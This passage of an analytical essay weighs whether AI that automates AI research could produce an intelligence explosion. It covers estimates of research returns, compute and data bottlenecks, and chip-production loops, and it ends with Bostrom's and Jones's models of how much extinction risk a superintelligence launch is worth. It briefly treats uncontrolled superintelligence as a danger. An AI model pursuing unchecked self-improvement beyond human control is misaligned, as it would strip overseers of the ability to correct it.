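Forethought thinks its central estimates leave out some progress. Counting better ways of using a finished model alongside better training might raise *r* by up to a factor of two. Counting advances that give models new abilities, instead of reducing the compute needed for existing ones, might double it again. These adjustments take its best guess to between 1 and 4. Adjusting upward is reasonable, but the sizes of the adjustments are guesses.

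Growing compute biases the estimates in the opposite direction. They all come from periods when researchers had more chips every year, so a method that credits every gain to researchers overstates their productivity. Forethought therefore lowers its guess to between 0.5 and 2 for a loop in which the number of chips stays fixed. On a logarithmic scale, 1 is the midpoint of that range.

Even if *r* is above 1 today, it must fall to zero when software reaches its limits, and nobody knows how soon it will start to fall. Forethought concludes that an explosion is more likely if AI takes over research soon, while many improvements remain, than if it does so after people have found most of them.

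### How high does *r* have to be?

A short explosion is possible even if *r* is not above 1, because a feedback loop that starts fast can produce large gains even as it slows. In Forethought's example, *r* is 0.7 and software efficiency first doubles in a month. Each doubling then takes 35 per cent longer than the last, but software still becomes about 30 times as efficient within a year. If *r* is 3 instead, each doubling takes 63 per cent as long as the last, and without any limit on software efficiency, infinitely many doublings would fit into less than three months.

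A thirtyfold gain is only about 1.3 years of recent progress. Algorithms have been improving about 3-fold a year, and Cunningham and colleagues cite growth in training compute of 4- to 5-fold a year, which together make roughly 13.5-fold a year. A software loop on fixed chips has to match that combined rate through software alone. Three years of progress at that rate is about 2,500-fold, or 11 doublings.

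The next table shows the starting pace the loop would need to complete 11 doublings in a year, and compares it with the pace of software that triples every year. Like Forethought's example, the table assumes that researchers never duplicate each other's work.

| *r* | First doubling takes | Speed-up over the recent pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 hours | about 1,300 times |
| 0.7 | 5 days | 46 times |
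| 1 | 33 days | 7 times |
| 2 | 109 days | 2 times |

Across Forethought's guessed range for *r* of 0.5 to 2, the initial speed-up needed for an explosion thus goes from implausibly large to modest. Allowing for duplicated work narrows this range. With the exponent *λ* at 0.6, a loop with *r* of 0.5 would need to start at about 120 times the recent pace, still far beyond what anyone expects.

Forethought estimates that the chips used to train a leading model could soon run millions of copies of it. It suggests, as a rough estimate, that full automation would initially cut the doubling time from six months to one or two. In the table, if the doubling time starts at one month, three years of progress fit into one when *r* is about 1. If it starts at two months, this takes an *r* of about 1.25. The threshold at 1 is therefore still a decent guide, but because of these starting speeds rather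 than because progress above it goes to infinity in the mathematics.

These figures also help to explain the results of Forethought's simulation, by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, which gave about a 60 per cent chance of fitting three years' progress into one year but only a 20 per cent chance of fitting in ten. At 13.5-fold a year, ten years of progress would require software to improve by more than eleven orders of magnitude, which is around the middle of the range the simulation assumes for how far software can improve. The simulation's probability that progress will accelerate is a judgement about the same uncertain *r*, so the results follow from that judgement and add no evidence for it.

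### Is the loop strong enough today?

Everything so far concerns a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop that exists now, with people still in it, could already keep accelerating without more staff or chips. They multiply three quantities:

loop strength = (growth of software efficiency / growth of research effort) × (research effort gained per unit of capability) × (capability gained per unit of software efficiency)

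The loop sustains itself if the product is above 1. The first quantity is *r*, except that research effort now includes chips as well as people. Cunningham and colleagues assume that software efficiency, staff and chips have all been tripling every year, which makes the first quantity 1.

They use the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate the third quantity. Across past models, scores rose by about 4.5 points with each doubling of training compute (6.5 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute). They assume that doubling the efficiency of algorithms raises scores by the same amount.

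They had almost no direct evidence for the second quantity, so they calculated how large it would have to be for the loop to sustain itself. The threshold is 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index must raise research effort by about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so the loop at Anthropic would have sustained itself if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had made the company's research about 15 per cent more productive.

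To estimate the actual gain, they start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, as Anthropic's staff reported, the gain was 4^(1/16), or about 9 per cent a point. The whole product is then

1 × (ln 4 / 16) × 6.5 ≈ 0.56

The loop was a little over half as strong as it needed to be. To reach 1, the 16 points would have had to make research nearly 12 times as productive.

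The fourfold figure is probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. Staff gave it for a different model, Mythos Preview, and were describing their own output, which is only one part of research effort. Technical workers in a 2026 METR survey reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, which would imply a weaker loop, with a strength between 0.14 and 0.28.

The estimate of software progress matters just as much. This table keeps the fourfold gain and the assumption that research effort triples every year, and changes only the growth of software efficiency:

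| Estimate | Growth a year | Loop strength |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small models | 1.5-fold | 0.21 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, frontier models | 2.5-fold | 0.47 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | 0.56 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5-fold | 0.64 |
| Ho, 2026 | 10-fold | 1.2 |

With the highest estimate, the loop would already sustain itself. I put little weight on that row, because research effort has probably also grown faster than threefold lately, which would lower the strength again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Still, published estimates of a single input differ enough to change the answer.

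Cunningham and colleagues describe a second way to estimate the middle quantity, from what companies spend. They treat one extra point on the index as worth 15 to 30 per cent more copies of the AI, and weight this by the share of the research budget that pays for running AI researchers. They don't know that share, but for the loop to reach the threshold of 0.15, it would have to be about half the budget if a point is worth 30 per cent, and essentially all of it if a point is worth 15 per cent. OpenAI's 100-fold growth must have started from 1 per cent of research compute or less, since no share can exceed 100 per cent. The 15 to 30 per cent range rests on research from 2023, so this evidence is weak too, but it also suggests that the loop was not yet self-sustaining.

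Cunningham and colleagues think the loop is getting stronger. An average over 16 points hides any recent change, and they note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Anthropic's informal polls in October 2026 would fit this, though they are weak evidence. The gain reported for the newer model was twice that for Mythos 5. By the formula above, a true doubling of research effort would be enough if the newer model were less than 4.5 points ahead.

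### Naam's lower estimate

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam is more sceptical in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* He estimates that the loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. If 1 is the break-even point, his estimate puts the loop's strength at 0.1 to 0.2, compared with the 0.56 implied by Cunningham and colleagues' figures.

The gap between them is smaller than it looks. In Cunningham and colleagues' formula, a strength of 0.1 to 0.2 corresponds to a productivity gain of 1.3 to 1.6 times over the 16 points, rather than 4 times. Anthropic estimates a speed-up of at least 1.5 times for Opus 5.5, which is near the top of that range, although this estimate is for a later model and for progress as a whole. Someone who distrusts staff reports of their own productivity could use the same formula and get a result close to Naam's.

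Naam supports his view with OpenAI's records of how often its models finish research tasks without help. They succeeded 86 per cent of the time on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. The longest tasks they could finish alone 80 per cent of the time were about 15 minutes long, and that limit was no higher in July 2026 than over the first seven months of the year as a whole. Extrapolating from benchmarks, Naam would have expected a limit of about 4 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol. AI 2027 had forecast about 11 hours for July.

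He acknowledges that the comparison is inexact because OpenAI's research tasks differ from METR's. The flat trend is harder to dismiss, though researchers may have started giving the models harder tasks as the models improved, which would hide some progress. These records measure how much of the work AI can do alone, and they provide little evidence about *r*. If the loop is weak because people still do much of the work, it could become much stronger once AI does that work.

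Naam expects AI to improve itself autonomously at some point. He doubts that this would lead to runaway superintelligence without a major conceptual breakthrough, but he adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

He also argued that AI progress showed no sign of speeding up, but METR's study at Anthropic, published two months later, found that it had sped up. Noahpinion also relays an economic argument from Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. That makes an explosion less likely than if ideas stayed equally easy to find. But ideas also got harder to find in semiconductors, where *r* was about 5, so the finding can't settle whether an explosion is possible without an estimate of how much harder AI ideas are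 getting to find.

### Would a larger workforce be worth as much as the models assume?

Estimates of *r* come from research communities that grew over years, but an automated workforce might grow a thousandfold in months, and its members might all think alike. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that friction will break the self-improvement loop, with more loss and repetition as a company adds compute and agents. It draws on an idea from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who called the growing difficulty of understanding intelligence a "complexity brake".

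In Jones's equation, more duplicated work lowers *λ* and therefore *r*. If *λ* fell from 0.6 to 0.4 while *β* stayed at 0.5, *r* would drop from 1.2 to 0.8. Past data already include duplication among human researchers, so the objection holds only if AI agents duplicate more work than people do. That seems plausible for copies of one model, although copies can also share results instantly and follow a common plan. Nobody has measured *λ* for a large automated workforce.

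The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel draws the opposite lesson from mathematics, according to Noahpinion. Models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, and three years later they solved a famous open problem. He thinks AI research resembles the kind of mathematics AI is best at, where persistence can uncover many easy discoveries. Cunningham and colleagues mention a less optimistic model by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty, in which AI agents are like apple pickers who quickly strip the branches they can reach, after which their returns fall sharply.

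Patel's argument and the apple-picking model could both be right, one after the other. Patel's argument is about how many easy improvements remain, and the apple-picking model is about what happens when they run out. If the remaining easy improvements are enough to double software efficiency 11 times, that is enough for three years of progress, however hard further improvements are to find afterwards.

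## Would shortages of compute, data or time stop the loop?

An automated workforce needs chips to run the AI researchers and their experiments. In the software loop, the number of chips stays fixed, so the inputs premise is easiest to attack on compute.

### Millions of researchers on the same chips

GovAI estimates how many AI researchers one company could run by dividing the text its chips can generate in a day by the text that a day of research takes. Models generate text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The chips OpenAI uses for running models can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. On RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research problems, models generated about 500,000 tokens on average in attempts of up to eight hours, which GovAI counts as one researcher's working day. That gives

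10¹³ / (5 × 10⁵) = 2 × 10⁷

or 20 million researchers. GovAI allows for an error of about a factor of ten either way, so its range runs from 2 million to 200 million. It took the method from Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025), in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, who arrived at tens of millions of workers but only for the narrow set of tasks AI could already do. Leading AI companies employ thousands of human researchers.

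The lower half of the range is more plausible. The models that used 500,000 tokens fell behind people on the longer RE-Bench attempts, so a day of expert work probably takes more tokens than that. Those chips also serve paying customers. If a company set aside a tenth of them for research, the central estimate would fall to 2 million AI researchers, which is still a thousand for each human at a company with 2,000 people.

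The number of experiments doesn't grow with the workforce. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs, and the rest to experiments. If the workforce grew a thousandfold and the number of chips for experiments stayed the same, a researcher who used to have a hundred chips would share one with nine colleagues. Each researcher's share would be even smaller if some of those chips had to run the AI researchers.

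### Can more thinking replace experiments?

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. Suppose researchers' pay doubles relative to the price of compute. A company that wants the same output as cheaply as possible will then use more compute per researcher. If *σ* is 2, it uses four times as much, if *σ* is 0.5 it uses 1.4 times as much, and if *σ* is 0 it changes nothing, because each researcher needs a fixed amount. Inputs with *σ* above 1 are substitutes, and inputs with *σ* below 1 are complements. (Tadepalli used *σ* for swapping one research task for another. Here it is about swapping compute for labour.)

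Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine research compute *K* and labour *L* into a single quantity of research effort:

*F* = (*γK*^*ρ* + (1 − *γ*)*L*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*), with *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

Here *γ* (gamma) is the weight on compute. The table shows the formula's output if labour and compute start equal and have equal weights, and labour then grows a thousandfold while compute stays fixed.

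| *σ* | Research effort multiplies by |
|---|---|
| 2 | 266 |
| 1 | 32 |
| 0.89 | 16 |
| 0.5 | just under 2 |
| 0 | 1 (no change) |

When *σ* is above 1, progress keeps accelerating if *λ* exceeds *β*, as before. When *σ* is below 1, the amount of compute caps research effort, however many researchers there are. Progress could then keep accelerating only if each discovery made the next one easier to find, in which case a fixed staff of humans could set off an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible.

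They estimated *σ* from what companies bought as computing got cheaper. Their 27 observations each cover one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or the Chinese company DeepSeek, between 2014 and 2024. Headcounts came from a commercial database, pay from company accounts and job listings, and compute prices from chip rental rates. They had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI's 2024 spending.

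They fitted the data in two ways and got opposite answers. When they used raw compute as the input, *σ* was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which makes researchers and compute strong substitutes. When they used the number of experiments a company could run near the scale of its largest models, *σ* was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, adding researchers without adding experiments achieves nothing.

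The answers differ because the largest models grew so quickly. A unit of computing became far cheaper relative to pay, and companies bought much more of it per employee, as one would expect if computing and staff were substitutes. But the cost of a single experiment near full scale rose faster than pay, and companies kept paying for such experiments instead of replacing them with staff, as one would expect if the two were complements.

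Whitfill and Wu give one reason to doubt the raw-compute estimate. If it were right, adding the size of training runs to the calculation should have left *σ* roughly unchanged, but *σ* fell sharply. The estimate is also sensitive to how compute prices are calculated. When they used a different method, it fell below the threshold of 1 to 0.89, though that is still within about one standard error of 1. They still describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar.

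The frontier-experiment estimate has a worse problem. Fixing research compute at a third of training compute assumes that the number of full-scale experiments a company could run never changed, but Whitfill and Wu wanted to measure the effect of changing that number. They acknowledge that this could make the estimate badly wrong. Both estimates also come from human workforces that grew over years, so they are weak evidence about the effect of a thousandfold jump in AI labour.

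A value slightly below 1 would still allow a large burst of progress. At 0.89, the thousandfold workforce in the table does 16 times as much research. With *λ* at 0.6, progress would be about five times as fast at first, then slow as research got harder. A value near zero would prevent a software explosion.

AI companies could get better evidence. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams random amounts of labour and compute or, more cheaply, asking managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

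### What a bottleneck costs

Amdahl's law applies to time spent waiting for experiments as well as to work that people still do. Suppose researchers spend 10 days of a 100-day project waiting for experiments to finish. Even if AI does everything else instantly, the project still takes 10 days, so it can go at most 10 times as fast. If waiting took 30 of the 100 days, the limit would be 3.3 times as fast, and if it took 50, the limit would be twice as fast.

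Even a tenfold speed-up would count as an explosion, so a bottleneck has to take up a large part of the work, perhaps a third or more, to rule out a short explosion. The law also assumes that nobody shortens the slow part. If the AI researchers in the example cut the waiting from ten days to five, the project would be 20 times as fast.

In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2011), the AI researchers Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel expected more intelligence to shorten experiments in this way. They were responding to a list of possible limits from the futurist Anders Sandberg, which included slow experiments. They argued that laboratories are plainly short of good scientists, and that it would be a strange coincidence if experiments were already running as fast as possible. They expected more scientists to find quicker methods.

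The argument is good against a fixed physical limit on the speed of experiments, but much weaker against a shortage of chips. A company that spends sensibly keeps adding researchers and chips until an extra dollar on either brings the same gain. It is then short of both because of how it spends, not by coincidence.

Loosemore and Goertzel's other replies also fit the software loop unevenly:

- If software proved too complex to improve, they expected AI to move to faster hardware instead. A loop with fixed chips can't do that.
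- If the first capable system needed a supercomputer, they expected a slower start, because there would be few copies. Like Bostrom's similar worry, this one looks weaker now that companies can run many copies on their training chips.
- They thought limits on communication between AI systems would hardly matter, because research divides into so many separate problems.

The economist Phil Trammell disputes that last point in a July 2026 report summarised in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. He argues that even with millions of virtual researchers, progress may be capped by how well anyone can divide, coordinate and recombine their work.

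### Getting more out of each experiment

The most obvious way around a shortage of compute is to run smaller experiments. Developers can already predict some features of large models from tests on very small ones. If researchers could learn just as much from tests at a thousandth of full scale, the same chips would allow a thousand times as many tests, enough to keep pace with a workforce a thousand times larger. But Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed saving like this doesn't change whether progress keeps accelerating. To change that, researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small tests.

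Some improvements also show up only at large scale. GovAI notes that the Transformer design, for example, brings large gains when developers train with a lot of compute but relatively small ones when they train with little. Researchers who tried it only on tiny networks might have dropped it. Small tests can also make an idea look promising when it doesn't work in larger models, and developers then pay for a full-scale run that fails.

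AI can also save compute by choosing better experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this ability separately from programming skill. A model proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a second AI system, the same one in every run, wrote the code and ran it on a single chip for up to 40 hours. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and their best attempt at each of the eight tasks set the standard. A model that matched that attempt's score with half the compute got a multiplier of 2.

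Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, at 2.3 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The multiplier of the best models had doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. If that rate continued, the multiplier would grow 16-fold in a year. That would be like running experiments on a chip 16 times as fast, which allows more rounds of learning from results, whereas having 16 times as many chips only allows more experiments in each round. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, the probability that better choice of experiments alone would produce a singularity rose from 51 to 88 per cent.

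That forecast extrapolates a long way from eight small tasks designed to give quick, clear feedback. Jaffe and Sherburn also scored models on the quality of their final result, regardless of the compute used, and this score kept doubling about every 14.6 months, as it had before. The models' speed at reaching an expert's result is therefore improving much faster than their ability to surpass it. Nobody has shown that skill with one chip carries over to experiments that need thousands.

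Some agents are limited more by how well they choose experiments than by compute. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) reports that when OpenAI's Codex repeated eight research projects on much more powerful chips, the average score an automated reviewer gave its papers fell from 4.51 to 4.26. Agents that can't use more compute well aren't yet short of it, but better agents could be.

More efficient training doesn't by itself increase the number of full-scale experiments a company can run. Suppose a new algorithm halves the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. The company will usually use the saved compute to train a more capable model, so a full-scale test of the next idea takes as many chips as before. Efficiency does help when researchers can learn what they need from a model at last year's level, which now takes half as much compute to train. GovAI mentions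 two other ways around a compute shortage: approaches that rely less on compute, and improvements to algorithms that researchers can work out without running experiments.

### Training time

A leading model takes about three months to train, sometimes longer. If nobody could shorten that, improvements that require a new model could go through at most four generations a year. To fit three years of progress into one, software would have to become about 2,500 times as efficient, so each generation would have to bring a sevenfold gain. For ten years of progress in one, each would have to bring a gain of nearly 700-fold. Training time alone therefore leaves room for three years of progress in one, but makes ten hard to achieve.

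Developers can shorten the wait by improving a finished model, for instance by training it further on practice problems or giving it better tools, which takes days or weeks. Forethought reports an Epoch AI estimate that selected improvements of this type helped as much as using 5 to 30 times more training compute. More efficient training also helps. If a model took three months to train, a method that is eight times as efficient can reproduce it in 11 days. But a company that uses the gain for speed can't also use it to make a more capable model. GovAI found no direct evidence of how far either approach can be taken.

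### Data, and answers nobody can check

GovAI cites a study which found that the supply of new text on the internet is on track to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the present rate of progress. A faster loop would reach that point sooner. People may also struggle to write useful examples for a model that is better than they are.

How much a shortage of text matters depends on where past gains came from. Cunningham and colleagues report two views. Anson Ho and colleagues think most new algorithms let a model learn more from the same text, so a shortage of text needn't stop progress. The AI researcher Beren Millidge thinks "most algorithmic progress is data progress", meaning better filtering of text and better practice problems. Developers can benefit from filtering only once, but AI systems might be able to produce practice problems in large numbers, provided there is a way to check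 the answers.

AI research generates much of its own data. An agent can change some training code, run it, see whether the model improved and learn from the result. In biology, the result may have to come from cells or patients, so the agent has to wait for the cells to grow or the patients to respond. A shortage of real-world data is therefore unlikely to stop the software loop, but it could leave AI far better at programming than at medicine, which would be a problem for the breadth premise.

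Tasks without a checkable answer could slow the loop. If AI can't tell whether a research direction is promising, people will have to decide, and the time they take becomes the slow tenth, or the slow third, in the Amdahl example. GovAI cites a theoretical result by Davidson, Halperin and co-authors that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research can produce explosive growth despite such bottlenecks. There are no data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they would hold research back.

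### If the software loop stalls

More chips would relieve a shortage of experiments, and AI could help supply those chips through the two slower loops that Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill of Forethought describe. In the chip technology loop, AI takes over research at companies that design chips or make chip-printing machines, so the same factories produce better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots also do the physical work, from mining materials to building and running factories.

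Between a software explosion and a full-stack one, which needs all three loops, they place an "AI-technology" explosion, which needs better software and better chips but no automated factories. Their estimates, which they call very rough, are:

| | Software | Chip technology | Chip production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main delay | Training a new model: months | Refitting factories and printing chips: many months | Building factories: years |
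| Chance that this loop alone would accelerate | about 50% | about 65% | about 80% |
| Chance with the loops to its left included | about 50% | about 75% | about 90% |
| Room for improvement, in factors of ten | about 12 | about 6 | about 5 |

These chances assume full automation and leave out obstacles such as regulation and war.

The figure for software is based on a guess that training the first AI to match top human experts will take about 10²⁹ operations. A human brain performs perhaps 10²⁴ while growing up and learning, so software that matched the brain's efficiency would improve by five factors of ten. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill guess that software could then improve by another seven factors of ten. Chip technology could improve by about six factors of ten before nearing Landauer's limit, the minimum energy physically needed to erase a bit of information, but the current kind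 of chip could provide only about two of those six. Chip production could grow by five factors of ten using energy captured on Earth, and by another nine if people captured the Sun's entire output.

Forethought puts recent AI progress at about tenfold a year, so each factor of ten equals roughly a year of progress. On these figures, a software explosion could deliver at most about 12 years of progress before reaching its limits, an AI-technology explosion about 18, and a full-stack explosion about 23, excluding energy from space.

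Production has the best chance of accelerating because robots can build robots. Twice as many robots can build twice as many new ones in the same time, and if they also improve the design at all, output more than doubles. Scarce materials could prevent this acceleration, though in the past innovation has more than made up for scarcity.

In Forethought's gradual scenario, the software loop is too weak to accelerate. Progress begins at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and speeds up as AI takes over the chip industry, until the doubling time falls to months. In a bumpier scenario, software improves a thousandfold very quickly and then stalls, and the chip loops slowly take over. In both scenarios, superhuman AI arrives years later than it would in a software explosion. Forethought thinks these scenarios have received too little attention.

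A shortage of compute for experiments could thus prevent a software explosion but only delay a full-stack one, provided the extra chips went to experiments. If a company instead used them all to train larger models, the compute needed for a full-scale experiment would grow as fast as the company's supply, and the shortage would remain.

Only a limit on the supply of chips itself, such as a lack of money or electricity, or political opposition, could prevent all three types. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, but leading AI companies pay for much of their growth with investors' money, and productivity may not rise fast enough to sustain that funding. Local opposition led to at least 20 American data centre projects being cancelled in the first three months of 2026. Loosemore and Goertzel dismissed worries about money,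 arguing that companies and governments would invest heavily once they saw a capable system. Their prediction has been right so far, as AI companies are already spending a larger share of American national income than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined, according to GovAI.

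## Would an intelligence explosion be good?

An intelligence explosion is a very fast way of reaching superintelligence, so someone can want superintelligence without wanting an explosion. The hope that superintelligence could cure every disease is a reason to want it eventually, but it is a reason to hurry only because people die while they wait. Likewise, a superintelligence that nobody can control is dangerous however slowly people build it, though building it slowly leaves more time to find a way to control it.

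Even Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect superintelligence to kill everyone if anyone builds it with present methods, may not object to superintelligence itself. Bostrom (2026) points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that they propose a ban of unlimited duration but seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, presumably after a very long delay.

### The case for hurrying

Bostrom expects an aligned superintelligence, meaning one whose goals fit human interests, to speed up medicine enormously. It might regrow the neurons that Alzheimer's disease destroys, or restore old people to youthful health. It could also help governments avoid wars and counter new biological weapons, so refusing to build it carries risks too. Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, add that there might be enough material wealth to give everyone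 a life today's billionaires would envy. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei similarly envisions a century of scientific progress in a decade.

About 170,000 people die every day, so Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to surgery for severe heart disease rather than to Russian roulette. The patient may die on the operating table but will certainly die without the operation. The patient therefore has to decide when to have the operation, since a better surgeon may become available but the disease won't improve in the meantime.

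Cures might arrive more slowly than the gains in intelligence. Anthropic has written that more intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use. Bostrom himself expects clinical trials to delay the medical benefits of AI that falls just short of superintelligence.

### How long is it worth waiting?

Bostrom counts only the interests of people now alive. He gives them 40 more years on average without superintelligence. With it, he assumes that everyone could have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for life, which works out at about 1,400 years. If the only choice is to launch now or never, and *x* is the chance that launching kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

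(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *x* below 97.1 per cent. The limit is so high because the gain in lifespan is huge. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33.3 per cent. Slow trials matter much less. If the new medicine took ten years to arrive after a successful launch, the limit would fall only from 97.1 to 96.4 per cent.

People could also wait while researchers make the launch safer. Suppose that safety work shrinks the risk at a steady yearly rate *r*. Waiting another year makes a failed launch less likely, but some people die before they can benefit. In Bostrom's model, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

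(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40, or 2.5 per cent) and *m*₁ is the rate after a successful one (1/1,400). The second column below comes from this formula, and the waiting times are those given in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Risk falls each year by | Launch when risk reaches | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
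|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, people should launch when the chance of killing everyone is 19 per cent. The wait should be short if safety work progresses quickly, because it is soon done, and often also if it progresses slowly, because waiting achieves little. People should wait longer if they care less about the distant future. Discounting each future year by 3 per cent lengthens one wait from eight months to 2.6 years.

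The death rate of 2.5 per cent is too high for the next few years because it spreads deaths evenly, as though a child were as likely to die this year as a pensioner. The 62 million deaths a year are under 0.8 per cent of the people now alive. Using the real rate in the formula lowers the 19 per cent to about 6 per cent and lengthens the wait from eight months to roughly ten years. Even by Bostrom's own standard, the case for hurrying is weaker than it appears in his table.

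He also considers a version in which safety work goes fastest once researchers can study the finished system. He then advises "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly until the system exists, then pausing for months or a few years before deploying it fully. An intelligence explosion would make this advice hard to follow. Progress would be fastest at the stage where he wants a pause, and the pause would have to both delay the system's release and stop it from improving its successors. He also warns that a badly designed pause could backfire. For example, if chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, progress could be explosive when it ended.

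### Growth against the risk of extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones, whose equation underlies many models of the software loop, asks how much extinction risk people should accept for faster economic growth. His answer depends mainly on a number *γ* (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. When *γ* is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, but when *γ* is above 1, no amount of consumption can raise wellbeing above a fixed ceiling.

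The case of *γ* = 2 is easy to work through. Let *c* be a person's consumption as a multiple of today's American average. Wellbeing in a year is then

7 − 1/*c*

which is 6 today and would be 7 with infinite wealth. Jones chose the 7 to match the value Americans put on a year of life, about $250,000, or six times average yearly consumption. If consumption grows at rate *g* and future wellbeing counts for less at a yearly rate *d*, the total over all future years is

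7/*d* − 1/(*d* + *g*)

Jones sets *d* at 2 per cent, of which half reflects a death rate of 1 per cent a year. Without AI, consumption grows at 2 per cent and the total is 350 − 25 = 325. With AI, it grows at 10 per cent and the total is 350 − 8.3 = 341.7. Using AI is worth a one-off risk of extinction *δ* if

(1 − *δ*) × 341.7 > 325

so the highest acceptable risk is 4.9 per cent. If AI also halves the death rate, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, *d* falls to 1.5 per cent and the total rises to 458. The acceptable risk is then 29 per cent. This table gives the highest acceptable risk in each of Jones's main cases:

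| *γ* | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With *γ* at 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk, because people who are already comfortable gain little from it. Jones finds values of 1 or less unappealing because they would make infinite consumption worth any risk short of certain extinction. In the more plausible rows, the case for accepting a large risk depends on longer lives rather than wealth. If the breadth premise did not hold for medicine, only the columns without a lower death rate would apply.

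The table also shows how much the choice depends on the estimated risk. Someone who puts the risk at 3 per cent would accept 10 per cent growth without longer lives if *γ* is 2 but refuse it if *γ* is 3. At 50 per cent, they would refuse everything in both rows.

Jones doesn't claim to have settled whether to stop AI. His model leaves out safety research, which might make it best to wait. In *‘The AI Dilemma’*, Houlden (2024) extended the model to include pauses. Houlden later found that a coding error had hidden some cases in which pausing is best. Jones's model also treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse and would accept less risk.

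### Whose lives count?

Bostrom argues that, among people now alive, the old, the sick and the poor have the least to lose and the most to gain from an earlier launch, so a policy that gives extra weight to the worst off would favour one. Some might object that people who have lived seventy or eighty years have already had a full life. He replies that the ill health of old age makes extra years seem less valuable than they would be to someone restored to youth. Even in poor health, old people often want to go on living. One study asked hospital patients aged 80 and over how much of their last year they would trade for excellent health, and over two thirds would trade a month or less.

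Counting future generations changes the calculation far more. In 2003 Bostrom argued that if future people count as much as people now alive, even a very long delay can be worthwhile when it reduces the risk of extinction. He wrote in 2013 that reducing that risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. At the present death rate, a reduction that small would justify a delay of more than a year and a half.

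If only humanity's survival matters, the launch formula weighs the risk of launching against the chance that something else destroys humanity first. Suppose this chance is 0.1 per cent a year (an invented figure) and falls to zero after a successful launch. If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining launch risk each year, the best time to launch is when that risk is about 1 per cent instead of 19 per cent. Starting from 20 per cent, that means waiting 29 years. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighed the same two dangers and was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

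Giving the future more weight can make people more or less cautious. Jones tried a much lower discount rate in the case of infinite consumption with *γ* at 2. The acceptable risk fell from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent when AI didn't lengthen lives, but rose from 30.4 to 91.2 per cent when it halved the death rate, because every later generation would benefit. But he assumes that the death rate would never fall without AI. If ordinary medicine halved it a century later, AI would only have brought the gain forward, while extinction would still deprive humanity of its whole future.

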